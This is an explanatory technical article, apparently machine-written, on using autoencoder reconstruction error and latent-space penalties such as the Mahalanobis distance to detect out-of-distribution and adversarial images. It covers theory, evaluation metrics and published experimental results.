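# Reconstruction error and latent-space penalties for detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution images

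## What is reconstruction error and how does it flag an image?

Reconstruction error is the distance between an image and the copy a model makes by compressing and then rebuilding it. A model trained only on familiar images, such as handwritten digits, usually rebuilds new digits well and other pictures badly. A detector can therefore flag an image with a large error, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar or that someone has tampered with it.

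Reconstruction error is mainly used to guard a classifier, a network that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A digit classifier labels even a photograph of a tiger as one of the ten digits, because it has no option for rejecting an image. Such wrong answers often come with high confidence, as Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. A detector that runs before the classifier can reject the photograph. Some detectors use reconstruction error alone, while others add a latent penalty, a term that raises the score when the model's internal code for the image is unusual. The oldest and simplest models used for this are autoencoders. Later work also uses normalizing flows, which are invertible networks, and diffusion models, which rebuild an image by removing noise from it.

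### Encoder, decoder and bottleneck

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder E maps an image x to a latent code z = E(x), which is a list of numbers, and the decoder D maps the code back to an image. The latent space is the set of possible codes. Training adjusts both parts together to lower the mean squared error over the n training images:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

This needs no labels, only images. After training, the score for any new image is

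R(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖

The double bars mean Euclidean length, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences between the original and the copy.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that, without some restriction, the best solution to the training problem is to copy every input unchanged. Every image would then have an error of zero, so the error could not distinguish between images. The common remedy is a bottleneck, a code with far fewer numbers than the image has pixels. For example, a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels holds 784 values. A code of 32 numbers cannot store 784 arbitrary values, so the network has to use what the training digits have in common, such as connected strokes on an empty background. When an image lacks those regularities, the compression loses detail that the decoder cannot restore.

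The size of the bottleneck varies a good deal in practice. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence against tampered images, used a digit autoencoder whose middle layers still held 588 numbers. Its autoencoder for small colour photographs did not shrink the image at all. It was trained to recover clean images from noisy versions, which also prevents it from simply copying its input.

### Why the error should mean anything

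The usual justification is geometric. A 28 by 28 grey image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. On this view, familiar images lie on or near a low-dimensional region called the data manifold. Shifting a digit slightly or thickening its stroke moves the point along the manifold, while scrambling a few pixels moves it off. If the decoder can produce only images on the manifold, and the encoder picks the code of one near x, R(x) approximates the distance from x to the manifold.

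*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) considers two-dimensional training points that all lie on the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal, so one number can describe each point. Suppose the encoder averages the two coordinates and the decoder writes that average twice. The point (2, 2) has the code 2 and is reconstructed as (2, 2), with no error. The point (3, 1) has the same code and the same reconstruction, so its error is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, which is its perpendicular distance from the diagonal. A point closer to the diagonal, (2.1, 1.9), has an error of about 0.14.

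Real autoencoders offer no such guarantee. The training loss contains only training images, so nothing in it forces the network to send an unfamiliar image to the nearest familiar one, and some unfamiliar inputs come back with low error. (In the toy case (50, 50) does, however far it lies from the training points.)

*ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf et al., 2022) cites results that relate the reconstruction error of denoising autoencoders to the log-probability of the data. For small noise, the difference D(E(x)) − x approximates the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the noise variance, so the reconstruction is shifted slightly towards more probable images. This gives the error a statistical meaning near the training data, but a small error doesn't guarantee that an image is probable, because the gradient is also zero at a local minimum of the probability.

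Papers report the error in several forms. For (3, 1), the Euclidean length of the error is 1.41, the squared length is 2 and the mean squared error per coordinate is 1. All three rank images of the same size in the same order, but a threshold set for one won't work for another. Changing the norm, the rule for measuring length, can change the order. Suppose one digit image is reconstructed with every pixel off by 0.01 and another with a single pixel off by 0.28. Both have a Euclidean error of 0.28, but the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences, gives 7.84 for the first and 0.28 for the second. For this reason, Meng and Chen used two detectors on digits, one for each norm.

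### Before deep learning

The first form of the idea used principal component analysis (PCA) rather than a deep network. PCA finds the flat subspace that minimizes the squared error when the data are projected onto it, and an autoencoder with only linear layers finds the same subspace. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, applied PCA to photographs of faces. In many of their tests they computed seven components, the "eigenfaces", from 16 training faces and rebuilt each new image as the average face plus a weighted sum of the seven. They used the distance between the image and its rebuilt version to decide whether the image was a face. In their illustration, this distance was 29.8 and 58.5 for two training faces and 5217.4 for a picture that was not a face. They needed this check because an image that looks nothing like a face may have the same seven weights as a known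 person.

Autoencoders date from the 1980s, when researchers used them mainly to reduce the dimension of data. In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (1995), Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck trained a network to rebuild positive examples of a class and treated whatever it rebuilt badly as negative. Around the same time, Petsche, Darken and colleagues trained a similar network on spectra from healthy electric motors. In laboratory tests, its reconstruction error was small for healthy motors and larger for a faulty motor.

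The reasoning has changed little since then. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes an autoencoder detector that scores each input by its squared reconstruction error, on the same premise that normal inputs are easier to rebuild.

### Setting the threshold

An error of 1.41 can be judged large or small only by comparison, usually with the errors of normal images, meaning images from the same source as the training set. The operator computes R for a batch of normal images and sets the threshold at, for example, the 95th percentile. About 5% of future normal images will then exceed the threshold and raise false alarms. The share of anomalies the detector will catch is still unknown, because the threshold was chosen using only normal images.

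The batch used to set the threshold should not include training images. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) scores only images that its network did not train on, because the network reconstructs its training images better than new ones. A threshold set at a percentile of the training errors would be too low and would flag too many normal images.

Meng and Chen set a stricter limit than 5%. They allowed each error-based detector to reject at most 0.1% of the 5,000 normal digit images in their validation set, or five images, and at most 0.5% for colour photographs, or 25 images. The first threshold therefore depended on a handful of unusual digits. A lower threshold catches slighter alterations but raises more false alarms.

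The share of flagged images that are false alarms depends on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate is run on 10,000 normal images and 100 anomalous ones. If it catches 90 of the anomalies, it flags 590 images in total, and 500 of them are normal.

Astronomers who use reconstruction error to search survey data for outliers also have to choose a threshold. *J-PLUS* (2026) ran an autoencoder over brightness measurements from a sky survey, and the number of outliers depended on the error threshold. The study also checked whether measurement error could explain the outliers, and found that for most of them it was smaller than the reconstruction error.

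A flag indicates little more than that an image is unusual. The astronomy textbook looks at the eight galaxy images with the largest errors out of 600. Five show two or more galaxies close together and two show a single large galaxy that fills the frame, but three of the eight have tilted frame edges, which are faults in the picture. The error also doesn't reliably show which part of an image is unusual. *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021) found on handwritten digits that maps of the error do not closely match the pixels that matter. *OOD-RL-Bench* adds that the error is not a calibrated probability, so doubling it does not double the chance that an image is anomalous.

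### Measuring a detector: AUROC and false positives

Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal images flagged as the threshold varies. The area is the chance that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it.

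Suppose three normal images score 1, 2 and 3, and two anomalous images score 2.5 and 4. Pairing each anomalous image with each normal one gives six pairs. The anomaly at 4 scores higher than all three normal images, and the one at 2.5 scores higher than two of them. The anomaly therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) describes a detector with an AUROC of 100 as perfect and one with 50 as uninformative.

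An AUROC below 50 means that anomalies tend to have lower reconstruction errors than normal images. At an AUROC of 20, the anomaly has the lower error in about four out of five pairs of one anomaly and one normal image, so a detector that flags large errors does worse than chance. Flagging small errors instead would raise the AUROC to 80 for that kind of anomaly. But the same model may score 95 on another kind, where the reversed rule would score 5, and the operator does not know in advance which kind will appear.

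The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of normal images a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalies. Lower is better. In the example, the threshold must be just under 2.5 to catch both anomalies. It then also flags the normal image at 3, so the rate is one in three. Some authors define FPR95 differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the normal scores and reports the share of anomalies the detector misses, so two FPR95 figures may not be comparable.

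### Unfamiliar images and adversarial ones

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different source than the training images, which are in-distribution. For example, a picture of a house number is OOD for a model trained on faces, even if nobody intended any harm by submitting it. An adversarial example is an in-distribution image that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it, usually by too little for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) formally defines it as an altered image x′ that stays within a small distance ε of the original x but receives a different predicted label.

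Researchers long studied adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separately, but one score might catch both kinds of image because both may lie off the data manifold. Osada and colleagues place adversarial examples close to the manifold and images like random noise far from it. OOD images lie off the manifold almost by definition, at least when they come from a source that looks different from the training data. For adversarial examples, this is a hypothesis with experimental support. Wiyatno and colleagues also list competing explanations, based on the nearly linear behaviour of networks or on features in the data that are predictive but fragile, and they call the question open.

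The hypothesis also helps less with detecting adversarial images than it seems to, because adversarial changes are small. A change cannot increase an image's distance from the manifold by more than the length of the change. If an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels of a digit by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If a detector's errors on normal digits already vary by more than that, the added distance is hard to detect. However, a real autoencoder's error may increase by more than 0.28 if it gives the altered image a very different code.

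### The attacks

Attacks differ in how they measure the change to the image. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L0 norm counts the pixels that change.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in one step. It computes how the classifier's loss, its measure of error on the true label, varies with each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). This limits the L∞ norm of the change to ε. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this with a smaller step size and clips the image after each step to keep it within ε of the original in the L∞ norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in its usual form, is BIM started from a random point inside the permitted region. Most tests limit the L∞ norm, and some limit the L2 norm.

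The other two attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool, which has L2 and L∞ versions, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has L0, L2 and L∞ versions, minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted penalty that falls to zero once the classifier errs by a chosen margin, called the confidence. This margin matters for detection because a higher setting makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label and usually requires a larger change to the image.

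In their basic form, all five attacks are oblivious, meaning they target only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can use an adaptive attack to target the classifier and the detector together.

### The datasets

A handful of public image collections account for most published tests.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey, 10 classes | 28 × 28 |
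| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | similar photographs, 100 classes | 32 × 32 |
| SVHN | digits from photographs of house numbers | 32 × 32 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 178 × 218 in the aligned version |
| LSUN | scenes such as bedrooms and churches | varies; shorter side 256 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 classes from ImageNet | 64 × 64 |
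| ImageNet (ILSVRC2012) | photographs in 1,000 classes | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 |

To test OOD detection, researchers typically train a model on one collection of images, then mix that collection's test images with images from another. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a near-OOD pair because both contain small photographs of similar things, while faces and house numbers are a far-OOD pair. Because most detectors take images of one fixed size, researchers resize the second collection to match the first. Resizing changes how smooth an image is, so a detector can respond to the resizing as well as to the content.

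## Why can an autoencoder reconstruct images it should reject?

The training loss covers only familiar images, so the region of low reconstruction error can extend beyond the training data, and unfamiliar inputs in that region look normal. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls this failure outlier reconstruction. Proofs of it exist for linear autoencoders and for deep networks on one constructed dataset. Most of the evidence for deep networks is experimental, and the experiments point to more than one cause.

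### The proof for linear models

Bouman and Heskes revisit a 1988 result from Bourlard and Kamp. They begin with PCA, which keeps d directions in image space and discards the rest. Let V be the matrix with these directions as columns, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Let x be an image, written as a row of numbers after subtracting the average image. Its code is xV and its reconstruction is xVVᵀ.

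Now pick any code c and decode it to the point a = cVᵀ. Encoding and decoding a gives

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The reconstruction equals the original, so the error is exactly zero. Nothing in this step limits the size of c, so every point in the subspace that PCA has learned has zero error.

Such a point can also lie as far from the data as one likes. If p is the projection of a training image x onto the subspace, Pythagoras's theorem gives

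‖x − a‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖p − a‖²

If *a* starts at the outer edge of the projected training images and moves outwards within the subspace, the last term grows without limit for every training image, while the reconstruction error of *a* stays at zero.

Suppose the training points in the diagonal example run from (0, 0) to (3, 3). The point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, although the nearest training point is about 137 away. A detector based on reconstruction error therefore ranks (100, 100) as less anomalous than (2.1, 1.9), which is among the training data but has an error of 0.14.

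The proof also holds for linear autoencoders that have reached the lowest possible training loss. Their encoder matrix is VC and their decoder matrix is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C, so C cancels and the product is still VVᵀ. Extra linear layers don't change this result, because a product of matrices is still one matrix. Bias terms only subtract the average image and add it back.

The theorem doesn't establish how often real anomalies lie near the subspace. Unlike the points in the example, images are also bounded. Two 28 by 28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √784 = 28 apart, so no digit image is as remote as (100, 100). The risk comes from images that combine the learned directions in proportions no training image has.

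According to Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, an unfamiliar image will have a large reconstruction error if it gets a code that normal images also have and the decoder turns such codes into normal images, because the reconstruction will then differ from the input. A large error is not guaranteed if the code lies outside the normal codes, as (100, 100) does by a wide margin. This is one reason to add a latent penalty to the score.

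### ReLU networks beyond the edge of the data

Most deep autoencoders use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Bouman and Heskes show that the same failure can occur with ReLU on the diagonal data. This happens if the encoder's bias is large enough to keep every training code positive, because ReLU then has no effect on the training points or on any point further up the diagonal. With a bias of 5, for example, the encoder maps (100, 100) to 105, and the decoder subtracts 5 and returns (100, 100). ReLU does help in the other direction. The encoder maps (−100, −100) to −95, which ReLU replaces with 0, so the decoder returns (−5, −5) and the error is about 134.

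They theorize that something similar happens with other datasets. A ReLU network consists of many pieces, each linear apart from a constant offset. Far enough beyond the edge of the data, moving further out no longer switches units on or off, so a single piece applies. If the encoder and decoder match on that piece, the error stays low for a long way, though it eventually rises if the match is imperfect.

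Their experiments on two-dimensional data fit this account. They trained small autoencoders with a one-dimensional code on 100 points from a single cluster, on two such clusters, and on a noisy curve. With ReLU and one cluster, the reconstruction error was close to zero in an area well outside the data, and lower there than in much of the area the data covered. The curve produced even larger low-error areas outside the data, including with a deeper network. With two clusters, a low-error area appeared between them.

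Networks with sigmoid units, which flatten out for large positive and negative inputs, did better. With one cluster, the low-error region ended roughly where the data ended. With two clusters, the error in a band between them was still lower than for many, though not all, normal points. Switching to sigmoids is not an easy fix because they make deep networks harder to train.

### Extrapolation and interpolation in digit images

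Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST digits. The latent space was small enough to search in full, so they decoded each point on a grid into an artificial image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

An autoencoder trained with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits had a low-error area near the code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the training codes. The image decoded from that point shares some features with the training digits but resembles none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed normal image had an error of 8.47. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these errors are presumably sums over the image, not averages per pixel. This is extrapolation, because the model reconstructs something beyond the data it has seen.

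With 0 and 1 as the normal digits, a low-error area lay where the two classes border each other in the latent space. The decoded image was a mixture of a 0 and a 1, and its error was 0.022, while the lowest error for normal images was 1.61. This happens through interpolation, as the model fills the gap between two clusters with images that belong to neither. Another low-error area, at the edge of the 1s, was harmless because it decoded to a slanted 1 that most people would accept as normal.

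These anomalies are artificial, and generating them with the decoder favours a low error because the decoder is already able to produce them. The experiment shows that blind spots exist and that an attacker could find them, but not that photographs or letters from another dataset would fall into them. The results also varied with the random seed and the choice of digits, and in some runs a blind spot vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Someone who has only normal images can't easily tell whether a given network will fail. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots before relying on a detector, and suggest gradient-based search when the latent space is too large for a grid.

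### A learned range can be too broad or too narrow

Extrapolation and interpolation both mean that the decoder can produce too much. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one failure and also describes the opposite failure. The paper calls the set of all outputs a model can produce its learned range. It assumes that normal data falls into several groups, such as different digits, and that each group lies on its own surface, which is approximately flat close up.

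For flat surfaces through the origin, they define three sets. The union contains every point that belongs to at least one group. The join also contains every sum of points from different groups. The meet contains only the points that all groups share. Suppose the normal data in three-dimensional space consists of two groups, one on the x-axis and one on the y-axis. The union is the pair of axes, the join is the whole plane through them, and the meet is the origin. The distance from a point to the learned range then depends on which of these sets the model has learned:

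| Point | Range is the join | Range is the union | Range is the meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), normal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 4, 0), anomaly in the plane | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 2), anomaly off the plane | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A model that has learned the join gives (3, 4, 0) the same zero anomaly score as normal data, though it can still detect (0, 0, 2). Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness. Under meet preference, a model with too little capacity keeps the features the groups share and loses those specific to each group. In the limiting case, it gives the normal point (3, 0, 0) a higher anomaly score than the anomaly (0, 0, 2).

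They prove that if a linear autoencoder's range includes every group, it also includes their join. The range of a linear map contains the sum of any two of its points, so a range that contains (3, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) also contains (3, 4, 0). Only a nonlinear network can learn the union alone. They also prove that the union is the best target among ranges that include all the normal data, because enlarging a range can only bring anomalies closer to it.

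The proof of meet preference is narrower, covering only linear autoencoders with a limited code size, equally common groups, and group-specific directions at right angles to one another. Suppose there are four groups, with variance 1 along a shared direction and variance 3 within each group along its own direction. Only a quarter of the data varies along any one group's direction, so the variance along that direction over the whole dataset is 3/4. This is less than 1, so a one-number code stores the shared direction, even though each group varies more along its own.

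All of this concerns an image's distance to the learned range, which equals the reconstruction error only if the network returns the nearest point in that range. An ordinary autoencoder may return a different point, so its error can be larger than the distance but never smaller. An autoencoder whose range is too broad may therefore accurately reconstruct images it should reject, but it will not necessarily do so.

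A test on artificial data from two intersecting lines agreed with the predictions. A linear autoencoder with a two-number code learned the plane containing both lines, and its mean error was 0.143 on normal points and 0.136 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 45.6. A ReLU autoencoder with the same code size had a mean error of 0.244 on normal points and 1.624 on anomalies, for an AUROC of 100. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructed both kinds of points badly, with errors of 1.386 and 1.435 and an AUROC of 42.2.

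### Digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal

Yamaç and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as normal, this time using the other seven digits as anomalies. A copy of Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder, which has a two-number code, reached an AUROC of 86.6. Widening the code to nine numbers raised the AUROC to 89.3, which suggests that two numbers were too few to represent the normal digits well.

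The average hides large differences between digits. To examine them, Yamaç and colleagues used a model in which a second autoencoder reconstructs the latent code before the decoder turns it into an image. This gives two errors, one for the image and one for the code. They set a threshold for each error so that the two tests together flagged about 5% of normal images.

The image error flagged 96.5% of the 2s, 95.2% of the 0s and 87.6% of the 8s, but only 12.3% of the 1s and 10.1% of the 9s. According to Yamaç and colleagues, the 8s lie mostly outside the range of the first autoencoder, which removes whatever makes them unusual. The code that remains looks like that of a normal 5, and the latent error flagged only 12.4% of the 8s. Yamaç and colleagues place the 1s inside the join of the normal digits but outside their union. The first autoencoder keeps what is unusual about the 1s, and the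 latent error flagged 57.6% of them.

The 9s are a different problem. For 87% of them, neither error detected the anomaly. Yamaç and colleagues attribute this to pixel distance, which places such anomalies close to normal digits. Even a model that had learned exactly the right range would give them a small error.

The two errors match the proposed geometry, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation for the 1s. A 1 has little ink, so its Euclidean length is small compared with that of an 8, and even a model that returned a blank image would have an error no larger than that length. Detection also depends heavily on which digits are normal, though these results don't settle the cause. A plain autoencoder with a nine-number code had an AUROC of 91.0 when 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 were normal, but only 70.4 when 1, 3 and 7 were the anomalies and all other digits were normal.

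### Why simple and smooth images get low errors

Zhou gives a mathematical reason why weak inputs tend to get low errors. On each of its pieces, a ReLU autoencoder computes Γx + B, where Γ is a matrix and B is a constant offset. The error therefore satisfies

‖x − (Γx + B)‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

where I is the identity matrix. The bound shrinks as the input gets weaker. In a network without biases B is zero, so an all-black image comes back all black with an error of zero, whatever the network has been trained on. Zhou proves only this upper bound. A strong input may have a large error, but nothing forces it to.

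Zhou tested the effect on features, the activations in a classifier's second-to-last layer, rather than on pixels. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the features' reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 36.7 against crops from TinyImageNet and 7.5 against crops from LSUN. The classifier tended to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images, and the autoencoder reconstructed those with less error. Dividing the error by the vector's length raised the AUROC to 98.6 and 98.1, respectively.

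Smooth images can get low errors even when they are bright. Suppose a model keeps only the average brightness of each group of four pixels. It reconstructs the values 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.7 as 0.6 throughout, an error of 0.1 per pixel. Blurring the image until all four values are 0.6 reduces the error to zero, because it removes the detail that the model can't reproduce.

Yamaç and colleagues observed this on photographs, using 200 video frames with five levels of added motion blur. They measured reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 10 decibels (dB) means that the mean squared error is ten times smaller. They compared a plain autoencoder, trained on 8,693 clean images, with a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training also pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

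| Blur level | VAE: PSNR (dB) | VAE: AUROC | Plain autoencoder: PSNR (dB) | Plain autoencoder: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.59 | – | 63.04 | – |
| 0.2 | 29.11 | 35.5 | 62.06 | 72.7 |
| 0.4 | 30.84 | 21.7 | 62.41 | 65.8 |
| 0.6 | 32.85 | 11.1 | 62.37 | 67.3 |
| 0.8 | 35.22 | 5.3 | 61.95 | 77.0 |
| 1.0 | 37.01 | 3.5 | 62.72 | 57.2 |

The VAE's mean squared error on the most blurred frames was roughly one ninth of its error on clean ones. Its AUROC was 3.5%, which means the scores were almost perfectly reversed from the expected order. The plain autoencoder failed because it reconstructed clean and blurred frames almost equally well. At 63 dB, its typical pixel error was below 0.1% of the brightness range, so the errors on the two kinds of frame differed very little. Training the same network to reject deliberately degraded copies restored the expected order at every blur level.

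The reversal depends on the kind of damage. When Yamaç and colleagues added random noise to 24 photographs, the VAE's PSNR fell from 26.49 to 18.86 dB and its AUROC was 99.8, so testing it only on noise would have suggested that it worked. This VAE reconstructs fine detail poorly, and noise adds fine detail while blur removes it.

Yamaç and colleagues attribute the reversal to the VAE's probabilistic training, but their comparison can't isolate that cause. They took the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion and did not train it on their clean images. It has about 100 times as many parameters as the plain autoencoder. It also compresses each image into a code with 1/48 as many numbers as the image, while the plain autoencoder's code has three quarters as many. The tighter compression alone might explain the loss of detail. For variational models in general, Bouman and Heskes cite a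 related theory by Havtorn and colleagues (2021) that a model can reconstruct both familiar and unfamiliar images because they share low-level features.

### The dispute over the "identical shortcut"

Another explanation is that the network learns to copy its input. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022), by You, Cui and colleagues, calls this the "identical shortcut". They trained three kinds of network on 15 categories of industrial objects at once, to reconstruct features from a pretrained classifier instead of pixels. In all three, detection improved at first and then got much worse, while the training loss kept shrinking. When they trained a separate fully connected network for each category, detection kept improving as the loss fell.

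They observed the fall in detection and interpret it as a result of copying. They support this interpretation with pictures of well-reconstructed defects and what they call a rough analysis of a single layer. A fully connected layer with as many outputs as inputs can copy any input if its weights are the identity matrix and its bias is zero. This shows that one such layer can copy, but not that a deep network will learn to do so.

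Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that the explanation is wrong because it overlooks the size of the code. They consider the two linear layers around the bottleneck, which reduce D numbers to d and then expand them back to D. To copy every input, the product of the two weight matrices must be the D by D identity matrix. This gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights, and they conclude that no solution exists if d is less than D/2.

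This conclusion is correct, though counting equations is a loose way to prove it. A standard rank argument gives a stronger result. The product of the encoder and decoder matrices has rank at most d, while the identity matrix has rank D, so a linear bottleneck cannot copy every input whenever d is smaller than D.

This condition prevents an autoencoder from copying every possible input, but a detector can fail even if the autoencoder copies only some of the inputs it should reject. For example, if the training points lie on the line where all three coordinates are equal and the code is one number, then d is 1 and D/2 is 1.5, so the condition holds. The autoencoder fails to copy (3, 1, 1) but still reconstructs (100, 100, 100) perfectly. In Bouman and Heskes' digit experiment, the blind spots also appeared, even though the code had only two numbers, far below the limit.

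Cai and colleagues themselves accept that a small code does not stop an autoencoder from reconstructing some abnormal regions. Their second argument is that the code should carry all the information in normal images and nothing more. They tested this by varying the size of the code on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two sets of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). The AUROC for selected sizes was:

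| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5 | 48.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 52.5 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 56.4 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 61.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 72.8 |

Both X-ray sets did best with a latent code of four numbers, but on the Brain Tumor set four numbers did much worse than 32, and a single number reversed the score. This is consistent with the idea that a range can be too broad or too narrow. However, finding the best size this way requires labelled anomalies, which the operator of such a detector usually doesn't have.

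Large codes do not necessarily lead to copying the input. On the RSNA images, Cai and colleagues found that reconstruction error stopped falling once the code exceeded 512 numbers, and that abnormal images still had larger errors than normal ones. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) reports that autoencoders without any bottleneck detected anomalies reasonably well on a range of datasets. It notes that nobody had proved that such networks always learn to copy, or that they never do.

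The plain autoencoder in the blur test is perhaps the closest thing here to a copying network, but it did not reconstruct every input well. It reconstructed sharp and blurred frames at about 63 dB but noisy photographs at only 26.49 dB, and it separated the noisy photographs from clean ones perfectly. It had learned to reproduce photographs in general, including blurred ones, so it is better described as reproducing too broad a range of images than as literally copying its input.

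Recent papers still use the copying explanation. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls the shortcut a fundamental challenge. *BoRAD* (2026) restates it as a failure to limit what the code retains, so that the model preserves each input's identity instead of learning what normal inputs have in common. This version is compatible with Cai and colleagues' second argument, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to impose the limit. *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the number of values in a code is only an indirect measure of the information it holds, because a single real number can in principle carry unlimited information. Its method adds noise to the code during training and testing, which caps the information at a known number of bits and permits a much larger code than the usual design rules allow.

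## What does a distance in the latent space add?

In published tests, adding a latent penalty to the reconstruction error has usually improved detection, sometimes by a lot when the error alone worked poorly. It has helped least with near-OOD images, and in some settings it has made detection worse.

### Measuring how unusual a code is

In the diagonal example, the point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but its code is 100 while the training codes run from 0 to 3, so a detector that also looks at the code can flag it. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) suspected that images can also have low reconstruction error even when their codes are far from the training codes. They trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on handwritten 0s and found other digits with lower errors than at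 least 48% of the test 0s. A threshold low enough to flag those digits would also reject about half of the test 0s.

Their remedy uses the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far a code z lies from the average training code in standard deviations:

D_M(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the training codes and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the code varies and how the numbers vary together. With a one-number code, the formula reduces to the distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. If the training points are spread evenly along the diagonal, their codes have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. The point (100, 100) then has a distance of about 114 and (2.1, 1.9) has a distance of about 0.58, so the distance correctly ranks (100, 100) as farther from the training data. But (3, 1) has the same code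 as (2.1, 1.9), so it has the same distance. Only the reconstruction error separates those two points, so the detector needs both terms.

The covariance matters once the code has two or more numbers. Suppose two numbers each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the code (a, b) from the mean is then (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36. The codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second code is more unusual because the two numbers normally rise and fall together.

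### Adding the distance to the error

Denouden and colleagues scored each image by

α · D_M(E(x)) + β · ℓ(x, D(E(x)))

where ℓ is the reconstruction loss. They trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit, treated the other nine digits as anomalies, and tried ten code sizes from 2 to 798 numbers. The table gives the AUROC at two code sizes. One is the size at which the error alone did best for that digit, which favours the error, and the other is 64 throughout.

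| Normal digit | Best size for error alone | Error | Error + distance | Error, size 64 | Error + distance, size 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 69.6 | 93.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 86.1 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 79.0 | 94.2 |
| 6 | 8 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 88.2 | 99.0 |
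| 7 | 4 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 88.3 | 96.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 77.8 | 83.6 | 59.6 | 89.6 |
| 9 | 8 | 91.6 | 94.6 | 87.2 | 97.3 |

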